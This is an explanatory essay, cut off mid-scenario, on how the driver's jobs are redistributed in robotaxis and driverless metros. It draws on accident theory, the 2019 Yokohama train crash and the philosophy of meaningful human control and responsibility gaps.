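# Human control and oversight of driverless shared transport

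## What did the driver do, and what remains when no driver is aboard?

Shared autonomous transport is passenger service by fleets of vehicles that have no driver. The best-known kind is the robotaxi, which a rider hails by phone and a computer drives. Small shuttles on fixed routes and automated metros are also included, although a metro has an easier task because it runs on its own track. The largest American robotaxi company now completes more than 500,000 paid rides a week. The driver of an ordinary taxi does much more than steer, and none of these rides has a driver aboard.

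Take a ride to the airport on a wet evening. The driver steers, brakes and keeps an eye on the cyclists. Halfway there a tyre-pressure warning lights up, so the driver slows down and pulls in to look. Further on a water main has burst, and a police officer is waving traffic through a red light and over to the wrong side of the road. The passenger feels sick and asks for a minute of fresh air. Outside the terminal a delivery van has boxed the taxi in. The driver reverses over a kerb to get out, and another car clips the bumper. An officer comes over, asks for a licence and wants to know what happened. It is a bad evening but not a strange one, and the driver has done seven jobs in the course of it:

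1. driving, which includes watching the road as well as working the controls;
2. taking over when equipment fails;
3. obeying police officers, firefighters and road workers, whose gestures override the signs and lights;
4. caring for the passengers;
5. moving a vehicle that is stuck or in the way;
6. being the person the law addresses, who holds the licence and gets the ticket;
7. telling investigators what happened.

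### What the automation takes over

An automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task while switched on, does the first job. Many private cars can steer themselves and keep their distance on a motorway, but engineers do not count these features as an ADS because a driver has to watch for whatever they miss.

SAE International, an engineering body whose terms most of the field uses, sorts driving automation into six levels by what the person still has to do. At Level 0 the person does all the driving, perhaps with the help of warnings or emergency braking. A Level 1 feature controls either steering or speed and a Level 2 feature controls both, but the person must supervise throughout. At Level 3 an automated driving system (ADS) drives and the person may look away, but has to take over when the system asks. At Level 4 nobody has to take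 over, because the ADS must cope with its own failures and with reaching the limits of the conditions it can handle. Level 5 would remove Level 4's limits on where and when the ADS can drive, and no company runs a Level 5 service.

The driver's seat can be empty at Level 4 but not at Level 3, because at Level 4 the ADS does the second job as well as the first. A driverless vehicle is one that an ADS runs with nobody aboard whose role is to drive or take over, which in practice means Level 4. It can be hard to tell from the pavement whether a vehicle is driverless. Tesla's robotaxis use the company's Full Self-Driving software in both Texas and the San Francisco Bay Area, but every car in the Bay Area still has a safety driver, so there is still somebody to do all seven jobs.

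A Level 4 system works only inside its operational design domain, meaning the places, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for. The area where it actually operates can be smaller and can change quickly. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had let its cars use freeways in five metropolitan areas. In November 2026 the company took them off all US freeways but kept them running on city streets.

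When an ADS cannot continue a trip safely, it tries to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state. This works well on a hard shoulder, but stopping in a live traffic lane lowers the risk of one kind of crash while leaving the car blocking traffic, with people inside who may not know what to do. On the evening of 31 March 2026, a number of robotaxis from Apollo Go, the service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the roads of Wuhan. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a report on the service's partial return to the city, relays one passenger's account. The car turned a corner and would not move again. A screen displayed a message to stay belted in and wait about five minutes for staff. After ten minutes, nobody had come, so the passenger pressed an SOS button. An agent soon answered, blamed a network fault, and offered a refund and permission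 to get out. The door opened normally. Nobody in Wuhan was hurt, but the passenger had to wait ten minutes and call an agent for information that a driver could have given immediately.

### Who does the rest

SAE's levels define who does the first two jobs. They were never meant to cover the other five, so a service can qualify as Level 4 even if the company does some of those badly. The third job is partly a driving problem, because the ADS has to recognise a waving arm and work out what it means. When it can't, a person working remotely usually does it instead.

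That person may help in two ways. In remote assistance, they give the vehicle information or advice, such as that a lane is closed or that a route around an obstacle is clear, and the ADS goes on driving. In remote driving, they steer, brake or accelerate the vehicle directly. The distinction determines who is in control at a given moment, but company job titles do little to clarify it. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, calls its remote assistants "TeleGuidance tacticians". According to a letter from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, Zoox undertook that these assistants would monitor its demonstration rides and that audio contact with the remote centre would be possible at any time.

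Software and support staff now share the care of passengers. A Waymo rider can ask the car to pull over, or tap a button to make it pull further ahead if the drop-off spot is poor, according to Waymo's *Announcements*. The rider requests where to stop, but the ADS still stops the car. Support staff handle harder problems, including those of teenagers riding alone. Fox 13 News' *Waymo expands driverless rides to teens in Tampa, other U.S. cities* lists eight cities where children of 13 and over may ride without an adult. If something goes wrong, support staff contact the teenager and, if necessary, the parent. People may see this change as a loss of supervision or as a relief from having to trust a stranger at the wheel. Some passengers clearly feel the relief. In Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026), a blind rider describes the stress of never knowing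 whether a human driver will refuse a guide dog. Waymo chose that testimony for an announcement, but it describes a real failure by human drivers to care for passengers.

The fifth job goes to remote staff when the vehicle can still move and to a road crew when it can't. The last two jobs are the hardest to hand over. A police officer who stops an empty car has no driver's licence to inspect, and an investigator has to begin with the company's records because there is no driver to question. Passengers can sometimes serve as witnesses, but often there aren't any. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found in California regulatory data that Waymo now drives nearly half its miles without a passenger.

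NHTSA is revising its technical guidance for automated vehicles for the first time since 2017. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* lists the main subjects as dealings with emergency responders, safety management systems, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash. Apart from safety management, these subjects all cover gaps left by removing the driver.

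### Where the fleets stand in late 2026

Waymo is the largest operator in the United States, though published counts of its service areas differ. Aguilar Prieto's report, from mid-November, gives 13. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, which relays a TechCrunch story from early December, gives 15. Waymo's own pages support 15. The company announced in September that Denver, San Diego and Tampa brought its total to 14 cities, and it then added Las Vegas. The lower figure probably includes only cities open to anyone with the app, since Denver and Las Vegas were still admitting riders gradually in late October.

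Waymo's fleet had about 4,000 vehicles in May, according to US safety filings cited in *Waymo launches robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (Alvarez, 2026). Paid rides have grown about tenfold since May 2024, when there were 50,000 a week, according to UA.News. Hubbard counts 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, so well over half of all rides appear to take place in that state. By the end of June the cars had covered more than 270 million miles with no driver, and Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes over that distance than its benchmark for human drivers. That comparison is the main argument for removing the driver, and it should be tested separately.

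Tesla's service is much smaller than Waymo's but is growing fast. It opened in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, and began to run some cars without that monitor in January 2026. By November it offered rides with no supervisor aboard in eight metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida. Texas motor-vehicle records of 21 October show 811 Tesla vehicles authorised for driverless operation in the state, though not all of them may be in service. Tesla's cars had driven more than 3.3 million miles unsupervised by October, roughly an eightieth of the distance Waymo had driven by June.

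Apollo Go is the service to compare with Waymo. According to FintecDaily's report of Baidu's results for the second quarter of 2026, Apollo Go was present in 28 cities worldwide, though that count may include places where it is only testing. Its cars had covered more than 350 million kilometres in automated driving, of which more than 240 million (about 150 million miles) were fully driverless. The difference matters whenever a company quotes a total, because automated kilometres with a safety driver aboard are little evidence of how the other six jobs get done. In Wuhan, Apollo Go's largest driverless operation, cars returned to some outlying districts in August after four months away.

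Zoox operates in Las Vegas and San Francisco, the fewest cities of the four. It had given free rides in both since 2025 and began charging in Las Vegas in August 2026. The permission to charge matters more than the size of its fleet.

### Cars without a wheel or a pedal

Most Waymo cars still have a steering wheel and pedals, but riders may not touch them or sit in the driver's seat, and can lose their accounts if they do. A Zoox vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals, and its four seats face inward.

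US safety standards were written for vehicles with drivers, so a vehicle without driver controls repeatedly conflicts with them. An NHTSA investigation found several apparent violations in Zoox's vehicles in 2024. In August 2025 the agency let the company use them for demonstrations, on condition that it remove or cover any statement that they met all the federal standards. General Motors abandoned a comparable vehicle, the Origin, in 2024, partly because of uncertainty over its missing controls, according to Transport Topics.

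The commercial approval came on 30 July 2026. It runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028, allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year, and lifts parts of eight standards. NHTSA (2026) lists them, and several cover features that help a driver see or stop, namely windscreen defrosting, wipers, rear visibility and brakes. Zoox still needed state and local consent before it could charge a fare. The legal ground for the exemption is that full compliance would keep off the market a vehicle at least as safe overall as a compliant one.

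That finding concerns the vehicle, and the agency kept tighter control over the driving. It will issue "Operational Authorizations" that can expand as the ADS matures. According to Carrier Management (2026), Zoox must also file extra reports on crashes and inappropriate stops, its remote operators must all be in the United States, and NHTSA can withdraw the exemption over major safety problems. The public docket also holds an emergency response guide, a rescue sheet and training material for first responders, which together have to provide what a firefighter would once have learned by talking to the driver.

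Critics think the agency accepted too much without evidence. Peter Kurdock of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a US lobby group, complained in ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) that there was "no data behind the promises". Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, responded to wider concerns in the same story by saying that an ADS never drives drunk or distracted and that the agency steps in quickly when it sees unsafe behaviour. The two points are compatible, and the exemption's conditions make most sense if NHTSA itself regards the driving as not yet fully proven.

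The brake pedal may be the next control to go, this time through a general rule rather than an individual exemption like the one Zoox needed. The federal brake standard currently requires a foot pedal for the main brakes and a hand or foot control for the parking brake, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. No federal standard requires an accelerator pedal, as NHTSA confirmed to Commercial Carrier Journal for *DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement*. In June 2026 the agency proposed to drop the brake-control requirement for vehicles that no human will ever drive. Cars with manual controls would still need the pedal. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* says that stopping-distance requirements would stay as strict as before. It also acknowledges that meeting them shows only that a vehicle can stop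 on command, and that standards for whether the ADS gives the command at the right moment are still in development. The agency extended the comment period on the proposal to 26 August 2026, according to The Brake Report.

Tesla's two-seat Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, began carrying paying passengers in Austin on 3 September. Tesla relied on its own certification that the vehicle meets the federal standards, and NHTSA opened an audit of that certification the same day. By late October, Cybercabs made up more than half of the Tesla vehicles authorised for driverless service in Texas.

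Sidley Austin's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that, under the proposed rule, the brake warning light in a vehicle without manual controls would have to be visible from every seat, because NHTSA tentatively concluded that passengers need the information. Passengers would see the warning but have no brake to press. The fifth job changes as well. If a car with a wheel and pedals stalls across a junction, the company can send somebody to drive it away. With a Zoox or a Cybercab, that person needs another way to command the vehicle, or a tow truck.

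## Does removing the driver make the system simpler or more complex?

Whether removing the driver makes the system simpler depends on what counts as the system. Drivers get tired, drink and misjudge gaps, and the car alone probably does get simpler in some ways without one. The whole arrangement of cars, staff, networks and public services that gets a passenger home may not, because removing one person can bring in other people and machines. For example, a stalled Cybercab may need a tow truck where an ordinary taxi needs only its driver.

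### Two control structures

Engineers who study accidents often describe a system in terms of controllers and the things they control. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Nancy Leveson lists what any controller, human or computer, needs: a goal, a way to act on the thing it controls, a model of how that thing behaves, and a way to find out its state. A thermostat's model can have just one or two variables, while a taxi driver's has to cover the car, the traffic, the city and the passenger.

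In a driven taxi, the driver controls the car with hands and feet and gets feedback through the windscreen, the dashboard and the feel of the seat. The passenger talks to the driver, a dispatcher sends jobs, police officers and road workers give signals, and other road users wave or stare. Higher up, a company and a licensing authority set rules for the driver and hear about complaints and crashes. Nearly every line in the diagram ends at the driver. If the dispatcher wants the car at the airport, an officer has closed the road and the passenger is about to be sick, the driver knows all of this and decides what to do.

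In a driverless taxi, the ADS takes the driver's position directly above the car, but many of the driver's other lines now lead elsewhere. The details vary between companies, but the seven jobs end up roughly like this:

| The driver's job | Who or what does it now | New message or hand-off |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Vehicle software, often with stored maps and data from the company's servers | Map and software updates to the whole fleet |
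| Taking over when equipment fails | Vehicle software, which seeks a minimal risk condition | A fault report to remote staff |
| Obeying police and road workers | Vehicle software, with remote assistance for unclear cases | Camera images and a question one way, advice the other way |
| Caring for passengers | Support staff, and sometimes the police | A call from the car or phone, or a request for a welfare check |
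| Moving a stuck vehicle | Remote staff, a roadside crew, or whichever officer or firefighter is nearest | A location for the crew, and instructions for people who have never handled the car |
| Being the person the law addresses | The company | A notice to an office instead of a conversation at the window |
| Telling investigators what happened | Vehicle logs, and the staff who retrieve them | A request for data |

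A driven taxi needs almost none of the messages in the right-hand column, because the driver would be both sender and recipient. In a driverless taxi, each of these messages can arrive late, get lost or be wrong. The new parties also have to talk to each other, because the support agent may know that the passenger is ill while only the remote assistant knows that the road is closed.

Some of the work now falls to people outside the companies. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarises a CNN investigation in which San Francisco officials said that police often have to help with stalled robotaxis. Waymo's staff have also requested welfare checks on passengers who did not get out when their ride ended, and responders have sometimes found a drunk rider asleep in the back. A taxi driver would have woken the passenger. Waymo told CNN that it had cut its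 emergency calls about passengers by more than half, so companies can reduce these hand-offs with practice. Without the number of calls, though, this reduction does not show how much work remains for the police.

### When every part works

These hand-offs could cause an accident even if no part breaks, which is how Leveson argues most accidents involving software happen. Leveson gives the example of a chemical plant in England where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred, the computer should leave all its controls as they were and sound an alarm. One day, the computer had just added the catalyst and begun to increase the cooling water when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and froze the controls. The water stayed at a low rate, the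 reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the atmosphere.

All the components, including the software, had worked as specified. The plant lacked a constraint requiring cooling water to be flowing whenever catalyst was added, and more reliable parts would not have supplied it. This is what Leveson means by treating an accident as a failure of control rather than of parts.

The reactor's rule resembles what a robotaxi does when it stops and contacts remote staff. That is usually the right response, but the robotaxi might stop across the exit of a fire station. Its sensors, brakes and radio link may all be working while the fire engine waits. The missing constraint is something like "do not stop where an emergency vehicle has to get out". Most drivers know this without being told. For a driverless vehicle, somebody has to think of it, write it down, turn it into software and test it.

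Leveson also expects problems where two controllers' responsibilities meet. She cites Leplat's example of a steelworks where a signal between the blast-furnace and transport departments stayed broken because each was waiting for the other to repair it. Leplat found that 67% of the steel industry's technical incidents with material damage happened in areas where groups worked together, although these were a small share of all working areas. Driverless transport has more of these boundaries between groups than an ordinary taxi service. When a car stops in a junction, the police may wait for the company, the company for its road crew, and the crew for the police to hold back the traffic.

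### Interactions and slack

Leveson took the term "system accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed the idea after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that some technologies will have such accidents however many warnings and safeguards their designers add. The combination of two properties makes them likely, and *When Accidents Are Normal* quotes Perrow's definitions of both. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other outside the normal sequence of operation, whether or not anybody designed them to. Tight coupling means there is "no slack or buffer or give between two items". AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a US health agency's note on the book, describes a tightly coupled process as one that has to finish within a certain period once it has started. Many health care organisations are complex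 in Perrow's sense, but of these only hospitals are tightly coupled.

An ordinary taxi fleet is very loosely coupled. If one driver misreads a sign, the other taxis are unaffected. A driverless fleet shares software, maps and a data network, so one fault can reach many cars at once, as happened in the mass stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan. The network also creates interactions that are easy to miss. If the car's request for remote assistance and the passenger's call for help both depend on the same mobile network, one fault disables two jobs that a driver did without any network. A diagram that shows remote assistance and passenger support as separate services would not show this shared dependence.

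A company can restore some of the slack, for instance by building cars that cope for longer without a connection or by updating a few cars before the rest. But Perrow warns that safeguards also add complexity and can cause accidents themselves. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped to cause the meltdown. Leveson gives a milder example from a NASA experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software. All the software problems in flight testing came from the system that managed the duplication, which was much more complex than the control software itself. Leveson does not share Perrow's fatalism, though, and thinks engineers can prevent system accidents if they identify the dangerous interactions and design constraints against them.

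Neither property is a measure of how many people will get hurt. A driverless fleet can have more hidden interactions than a taxi company and still have far fewer crashes, because most ordinary crashes have simple causes, such as a driver looking at a phone. Perrow's argument is more useful for predicting what kinds of accident will remain once these crashes are gone.

### The case for an empty driver's seat

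The driverless taxi looks much better when compared with a car that drives itself under human supervision than with an ordinary taxi. The best argument for it comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, whose *Ironies of Automation* (1983) looked at the operators of industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate a process because they think the operator is unreliable, but they then leave the operator to do whatever they could not automate and to check that the automation is working.

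Bainbridge gives several reasons why people do this badly. Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Manual skills fade without use, and operators need them most in an emergency. Operators also need time to work out what the process is doing. Those who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to do this, but an operator who has to take over suddenly must act on very little information. More fundamentally, if the computer was given the job because it decides faster and better than a person, a person cannot check its decisions as it makes them.

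All of this describes Level 2 and Level 3 driving fairly well, except that drivers have seconds to prepare rather than the plant operators' half an hour. People can also experience mode confusion, in which they believe the automation is doing one thing while it is doing another. Leveson describes an Airbus A320 approaching Bangalore. The pilot had switched off one of the two flight directors, which display guidance to the crew, and assumed that the co-pilot would switch off the other, but the co-pilot did not. When the crew selected a lower altitude, the aircraft entered a descent mode that did not hold its speed as they expected, which contributed to a crash short of the runway.

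A vehicle with nobody in charge on board cannot have a drowsy supervisor, a botched handover to the driver's seat or a driver who is mistaken about which driving mode is active. Removing these well-known causes of accidents makes the system simpler. In *Conceptualising Automated Driving Shared Control Hazard Causes*, a doctoral thesis at the University of York, Monkhouse (2022) had to develop a special method for analysing what can go wrong when a person and a machine share the driving. Much of that analysis becomes unnecessary if nobody on board shares the driving.

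Monkhouse's thesis also contains evidence that removing the driver makes the system more complex. Practitioners at a workshop said the challenges of automated driving included larger and more complex safety analyses and the need to treat the vehicle as a system of systems. Car engineers have long relied on the driver to limit the harm from a fault. If the brakes pull slightly to one side, for example, the driver steers against them. Without a driver, engineers have to find another way to handle every fault they used to leave to the driver.

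Bainbridge advises that a system should shut down automatically, without waiting for a person to work out what is wrong, where shutting down is simple and causes little disruption. This advice fits Level 4 better than the levels below it. A taxi on a quiet street can shut down this way, unlike an aircraft in flight. The minimal risk condition applies the same idea, although stopping is disruptive when the car blocks a traffic lane.

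The ironies also appear outside the car. Remote staff handle the cases that designers could not automate, and they join each one without having followed the trip. A firefighter who meets a stranded robotaxi twice a year has even less practice. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training people, because those people rarely practise. Companies have therefore removed a bad job from inside the car and created several smaller ones outside it. The new jobs are probably safer, since a remote assistant who falls asleep does not usually cause a collision, but there are more of them and they are spread across different organisations.

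### What a fenced track makes easier

Automated metros have carried passengers without drivers since the early 1980s, when lines opened in Kobe and Lille. They are the best evidence that removing the driver can work for decades, though much of their success is due to their surroundings.

The Kanazawa Seaside Line in Yokohama is a good example because the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021), written after an accident there, describes in unusual detail how the line works. The line opened in 1989 with drivers, ran automatically with crew aboard from 1992, and removed the crew in 1994. Its rubber-tyred trains run on 10.8 km of their own double track. Every platform has gates that open and close with the train doors. Equipment along the track detects which section each train is in and sends it a speed limit, and a train that exceeds the limit brakes automatically.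 In the control office, one dispatcher watches the power supply and other facilities while two watch all the trains and stations, and they can stop one train or all of them.

Each of these features reduces what the automation has to do. A train on its own track does not have to steer or detect whether a cyclist has seen it. Platform gates keep people off the track, so the train does not have to recognise a child who has fallen there. Because the signalling holds other trains back, a stopped train is normally safe. Two people can watch the whole line because so few things can happen on it.

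Very little of this is possible on a city street. Gates along every kerb would stop people from crossing the road or getting to the shops. A robotaxi company also has no authority over other vehicles, so it can't send a speed limit to the van behind its car. It can make the task easier by keeping its cars off certain roads, as Waymo did when it left the freeways, but it can't remove other people and vehicles from the roads it still uses.

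### The train that ran backwards

Even a fenced track does not remove every hidden interaction. Japan Today's *Driverless trains back on track in Yokohama with drivers* reports that an automated train in Osaka malfunctioned in October 1993 and injured more than 200 passengers. Yokohama's driverless line had no accidents for its first 30 years, according to its operator. On 1 June 2019, a five-car train carrying 25 passengers left the line's Shin-Sugita terminus in the wrong direction. It travelled about 24 metres in eight seconds and hit a buffer at 25 km/h, though the buffer was designed for only 10 km/h. The crash injured 17 people, 12 of them seriously.

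The crash began with the failure of one wire. Two wires controlled which way the train's motors turned, one live on outbound trips and the other on inbound trips. The outbound wire had probably been touching a rough steel edge since the train left the factory in 2013, and vibration slowly wore away its insulation. It short-circuited and broke less than an hour before the crash.

The train carried on normally because, when neither wire was live, the motor controllers kept to the last direction in their memory, which was still outbound. At the far end of the line, the inbound wire became live as usual and the train returned to Shin-Sugita. There the inbound wire switched off correctly, but the broken outbound wire could not become live, so the direction in memory remained inbound. When the command to apply power arrived by a separate wire, the motors drove the train towards the end of the track.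 Bainbridge had warned that automation can hide a developing fault by compensating for it, and wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Here the memory compensated for the broken wire until the end of the outbound trip, and the inbound trip did not need that wire.

Several checks could have caught the error. The station's equipment compared the direction it had ordered with the direction the train reported, and they matched. But the train's report came from a different pair of wires, which selected the driving desk at one end of the train and were intact. The designers had intended to report the state of the direction wires, but changed the plan because a train that overshot its stopping point had to inch backwards, which would have produced a false mismatch. Leveson describes the same kind of mistake at Three Mile Island, where an indicator showed that power had reached a valve but not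 what the valve had done.

The train also had a detector for backward movement, but it compared the rotation of the wheels with the live direction wire, so it could not work with both wires dead. Another safeguard should have stopped any train that ran past the platform towards the buffer, but it depended on an antenna at the opposite end of the train. The antenna reached the protected section 86 millimetres after the train had hit the buffer. The emergency brake came on only when the impact jolted a door open. The dispatchers had received no warning before departure, and they learned what had happened partly from a passenger's call.

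Each design was reasonable in its original setting. On ordinary Japanese trains, a motor controller can safely store a direction because the power command reaches it only when a direction command is present. The line's older trains sent the two commands separately, but their controllers had no such memory, so a broken wire would have left them standing at the platform. The new trains combined the memory with the separate commands. The operator and the train's manufacturer held 32 design meetings, and 31 more with the device makers, but nobody examined what would happen if the direction wire broke. The operator believed the manufacturer was responsible for the whole vehicle, while the manufacturer believed each supplier was responsible for the safety of its own device.

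The Japan Transport Safety Board concludes that a railway with unmanned trains is more complex than a crewed one, because the equipment has to detect every abnormal condition itself, without a crew who can notice that something is wrong and stop. In the accident the board investigated, a driver would probably have noticed the train moving the wrong way and had a few seconds to brake. The accident also depended on a poor design, since the six other Japanese operators of unmanned lines already compared several separate signals about direction and did not let a train move if the signals did not match.

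Trains returned within days with drivers aboard, at around 60% of the usual number. The operator then changed the equipment so that:

- the train's report of its direction comes from the direction wires themselves;
- the motors run only when exactly one of those wires is live;
- the emergency brake comes on if the wheels turn while both wires are dead.

It also ended the backward inching that had led to the misleading report, protected the wiring on its other trains, and did a formal hazard analysis. By the end of August, officials were attending tests for a return to automatic running. The board recommended that future projects decide who is responsible for the whole system before design starts.

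These repairs substituted specific rules for a crew member's general ability to notice trouble, which is manageable on a railway. A train can go in only two directions, a few wires are enough to check which one it has taken, and it can wait at a platform until the signals agree. A robotaxi has no platform to wait at, and it has to work out whether a road is closed, whether a gesture is meant for it and whether the water ahead is shallow, usually without a second signal to confirm the answer.

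## What does meaningful human control mean when nobody is driving?

A taxi driver controls the taxi by steering it. Nobody steers a driverless taxi, so any human control over it must be of another kind. According to the idea of meaningful human control, people can control a machine that nobody operates, as long as it responds to the right human reasons and somebody understands it well enough to answer for what it does.

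### From weapons to cars

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which, once launched, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Critics doubted that such weapons could tell a civilian from a combatant, and many thought it wrong in principle for a machine to decide who dies. They also feared that nobody would be held responsible for an unlawful killing. Article 36, a campaign group, proposed that humans rather than computers should stay in control of decisions to use force, and so remain morally responsible for them. The principle won wide support, but it did not specify what the law should prohibit or what engineers should build.

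In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, try to work out what meaningful human control requires, beginning with cases that fall short of it. An operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is "in the loop" but controls very little. Even somebody with real influence over a machine may lack control if they cannot react in time or do not know what the machine can do. It is unfair to hold such a person legally responsible, and courts may struggle to enforce that responsibility. Bainbridge's plant operators, left to supervise automation they could not really check, were in much the same position.

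The positive part of the theory borrows from the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with agoraphobia may see a person in the street who needs help and recognise a good reason to go out, but still be unable to go, because the process behind their behaviour does not respond to reasons. Someone who settles an important question by tossing a coin can't blame the coin, because they chose to rely on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an automated system as part of the process through which people act, so they turn these two requirements into conditions on the system.

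### Tracking and tracing

The tracking condition requires a system to "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". Getting the right result is not enough to meet it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a test from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who asked whether a person would still hold a belief if it were false. They ask whether a machine would have behaved differently if the facts or the reasons had been different. One image classifier separated wolves from huskies very well, but it did so by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A robotaxi could fail in the same way if it stopped at red lights only because the car in front had stopped, since it would then run the light when it was first in the queue.

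In traffic, the relevant reasons include all the rules of the road and some unwritten conventions, but not an individual driver's interpretation of them. Infrastructure can help the vehicle respond to these reasons. A city could give separate lanes to automated cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists, which would help the cars just as the platform gates help the trains in Yokohama.

Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. The usual example is a drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car when it crashes but is responsible for having chosen to drink before driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend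 this from one person's earlier actions to a chain of people, so responsibility for a car's behaviour may trace back to an engineer or a manager.

Neither tracking nor tracing requires a hand on the wheel. Tracking can hold through any number of layers of software and devices, and the person who satisfies tracing may never have sat in the car. Holding the wheel does not guarantee tracking either, because the driver may be asleep.

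Finding both kinds of understanding in one person is harder than it looks. In an example from the weapons debate, the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Tracing fails here even though nobody intends any misuse. The condition is meant partly to find the right person after an accident, but mainly to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent one.

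Meaningful human control does not guarantee good behaviour. A fleet that avoided poor neighbourhoods because its managers preferred rich customers could satisfy both conditions.

### Near and distant reasons

A driverless taxi has to respond to many people, and they do not all influence it in the same way. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, worked on the tracking condition for cars that can switch between manual and automated driving. Their approach places reasons on a scale according to how close they are to the vehicle's behaviour. A proximal reason is specific and immediate, such as a wish to stop at this kerb. A distal reason is more general and further away in time, such as society's interest in letting ambulances through. For a robotaxi the scale might look like this, starting with the nearest:

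| Reason | Whose it is | How it reaches the car |
|---|---|---|
| "Stop here, I feel sick" | The passenger | A button or a call during the ride |
| "This lane is closed, go round" | A remote assistant | Advice during the ride |
| "Stay away from the stadium tonight" | An operations manager | A temporary change to the service area |
| "Leave cyclists more room" | A software engineer | An update to the fleet |
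| "Ambulances must get through" | Legislators, on behalf of the public | Traffic law, which engineers turn into software |

All five people can count as controllers to the extent that the car's behaviour would change if their reasons changed. A white paper from SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, describes legislation and the operational design domain as the most distant forms of control. A vehicle's limits on its own driving are a closer form, for instance when an update gives it a low top speed and makes it keep more distance from other vehicles.

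The scale measures closeness, not importance. If the passenger wants to stop here and an ambulance needs the lane, the passenger's reason is closer, but the ambulance should take priority. Somebody has to settle such conflicts in advance, and it matters who does. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio, 2023) discusses drivers who break a traffic rule for a good reason, such as stopping where they normally shouldn't so an emergency vehicle can pass. A human driver can explain this to a judge afterwards. If engineers program cars to break rules whenever human drivers usually do, they take over a decision that belongs to elected legislators. On this account, the better question is who should control which part of the system. The driver's operational role can then shrink without people losing control.

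### Four responsibility gaps

A responsibility gap is a harm or failure for which nobody can fairly be held to answer. Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in 2004 because machines that learn may behave in ways that no person could predict. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this was only part of the problem. Large bureaucracies had such gaps long before they had learning machines, because so many people contribute to each decision. They distinguish four kinds, and a driverless fleet could have any of them:

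- In a culpability gap, there is nobody whom it would be fair to blame. One team adds a new type of lane to the map and another updates the route planner. Each change is sound and well tested, but together they send a robotaxi into a cyclist in a way that neither team could reasonably have foreseen.
- In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain to each other what happened and why. A passenger asks why the car braked so hard. The support agent asks an engineer, who can find the moment in the log but cannot say why the software treated a shadow as an obstacle.
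- In a public accountability gap, a public body cannot explain its decisions to citizens. A city lets robotaxis use a bus lane and then cannot tell residents why it keeps doing so, because only the company's analysts can interpret the data behind the decision.
- In an active responsibility gap, people do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or they lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. A manager whose bonus depends on completed rides thinks of blocked driveways as the city's problem.

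Focusing on the driver can obscure who else had control over a crash. In Arizona in 2018, for example, an Uber test car in automated mode killed a pedestrian while a human operator was aboard. The legal process concentrated on the operator, who could have intervened. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that Uber had chosen to test features on public roads before they were safe, and that Arizona had allowed the tests to attract technology companies. With no operator to blame in a driverless car, attention may shift to these more distant decisions, or nobody may be held responsible. Even if liability law determines who pays, it may not establish who could have prevented the harm.

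*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that existing definitions of responsibility gaps are defective and would replace them with two narrower concepts, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Separating problems of knowledge from problems of control is useful in practice because they can need different fixes.

### A robotaxi outside a fire station

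Suppose a robotaxi stops behind a lorry that is unloading and sends a request to remote staff. A remote assistant sees the lorry on the forward camera, expects it to leave soon, and advises the car to wait. But the car is blocking the exit of a fire station, whose doors are to the right, outside the picture on the assistant's screen. A minute later the doors open and a fire engine cannot get out.

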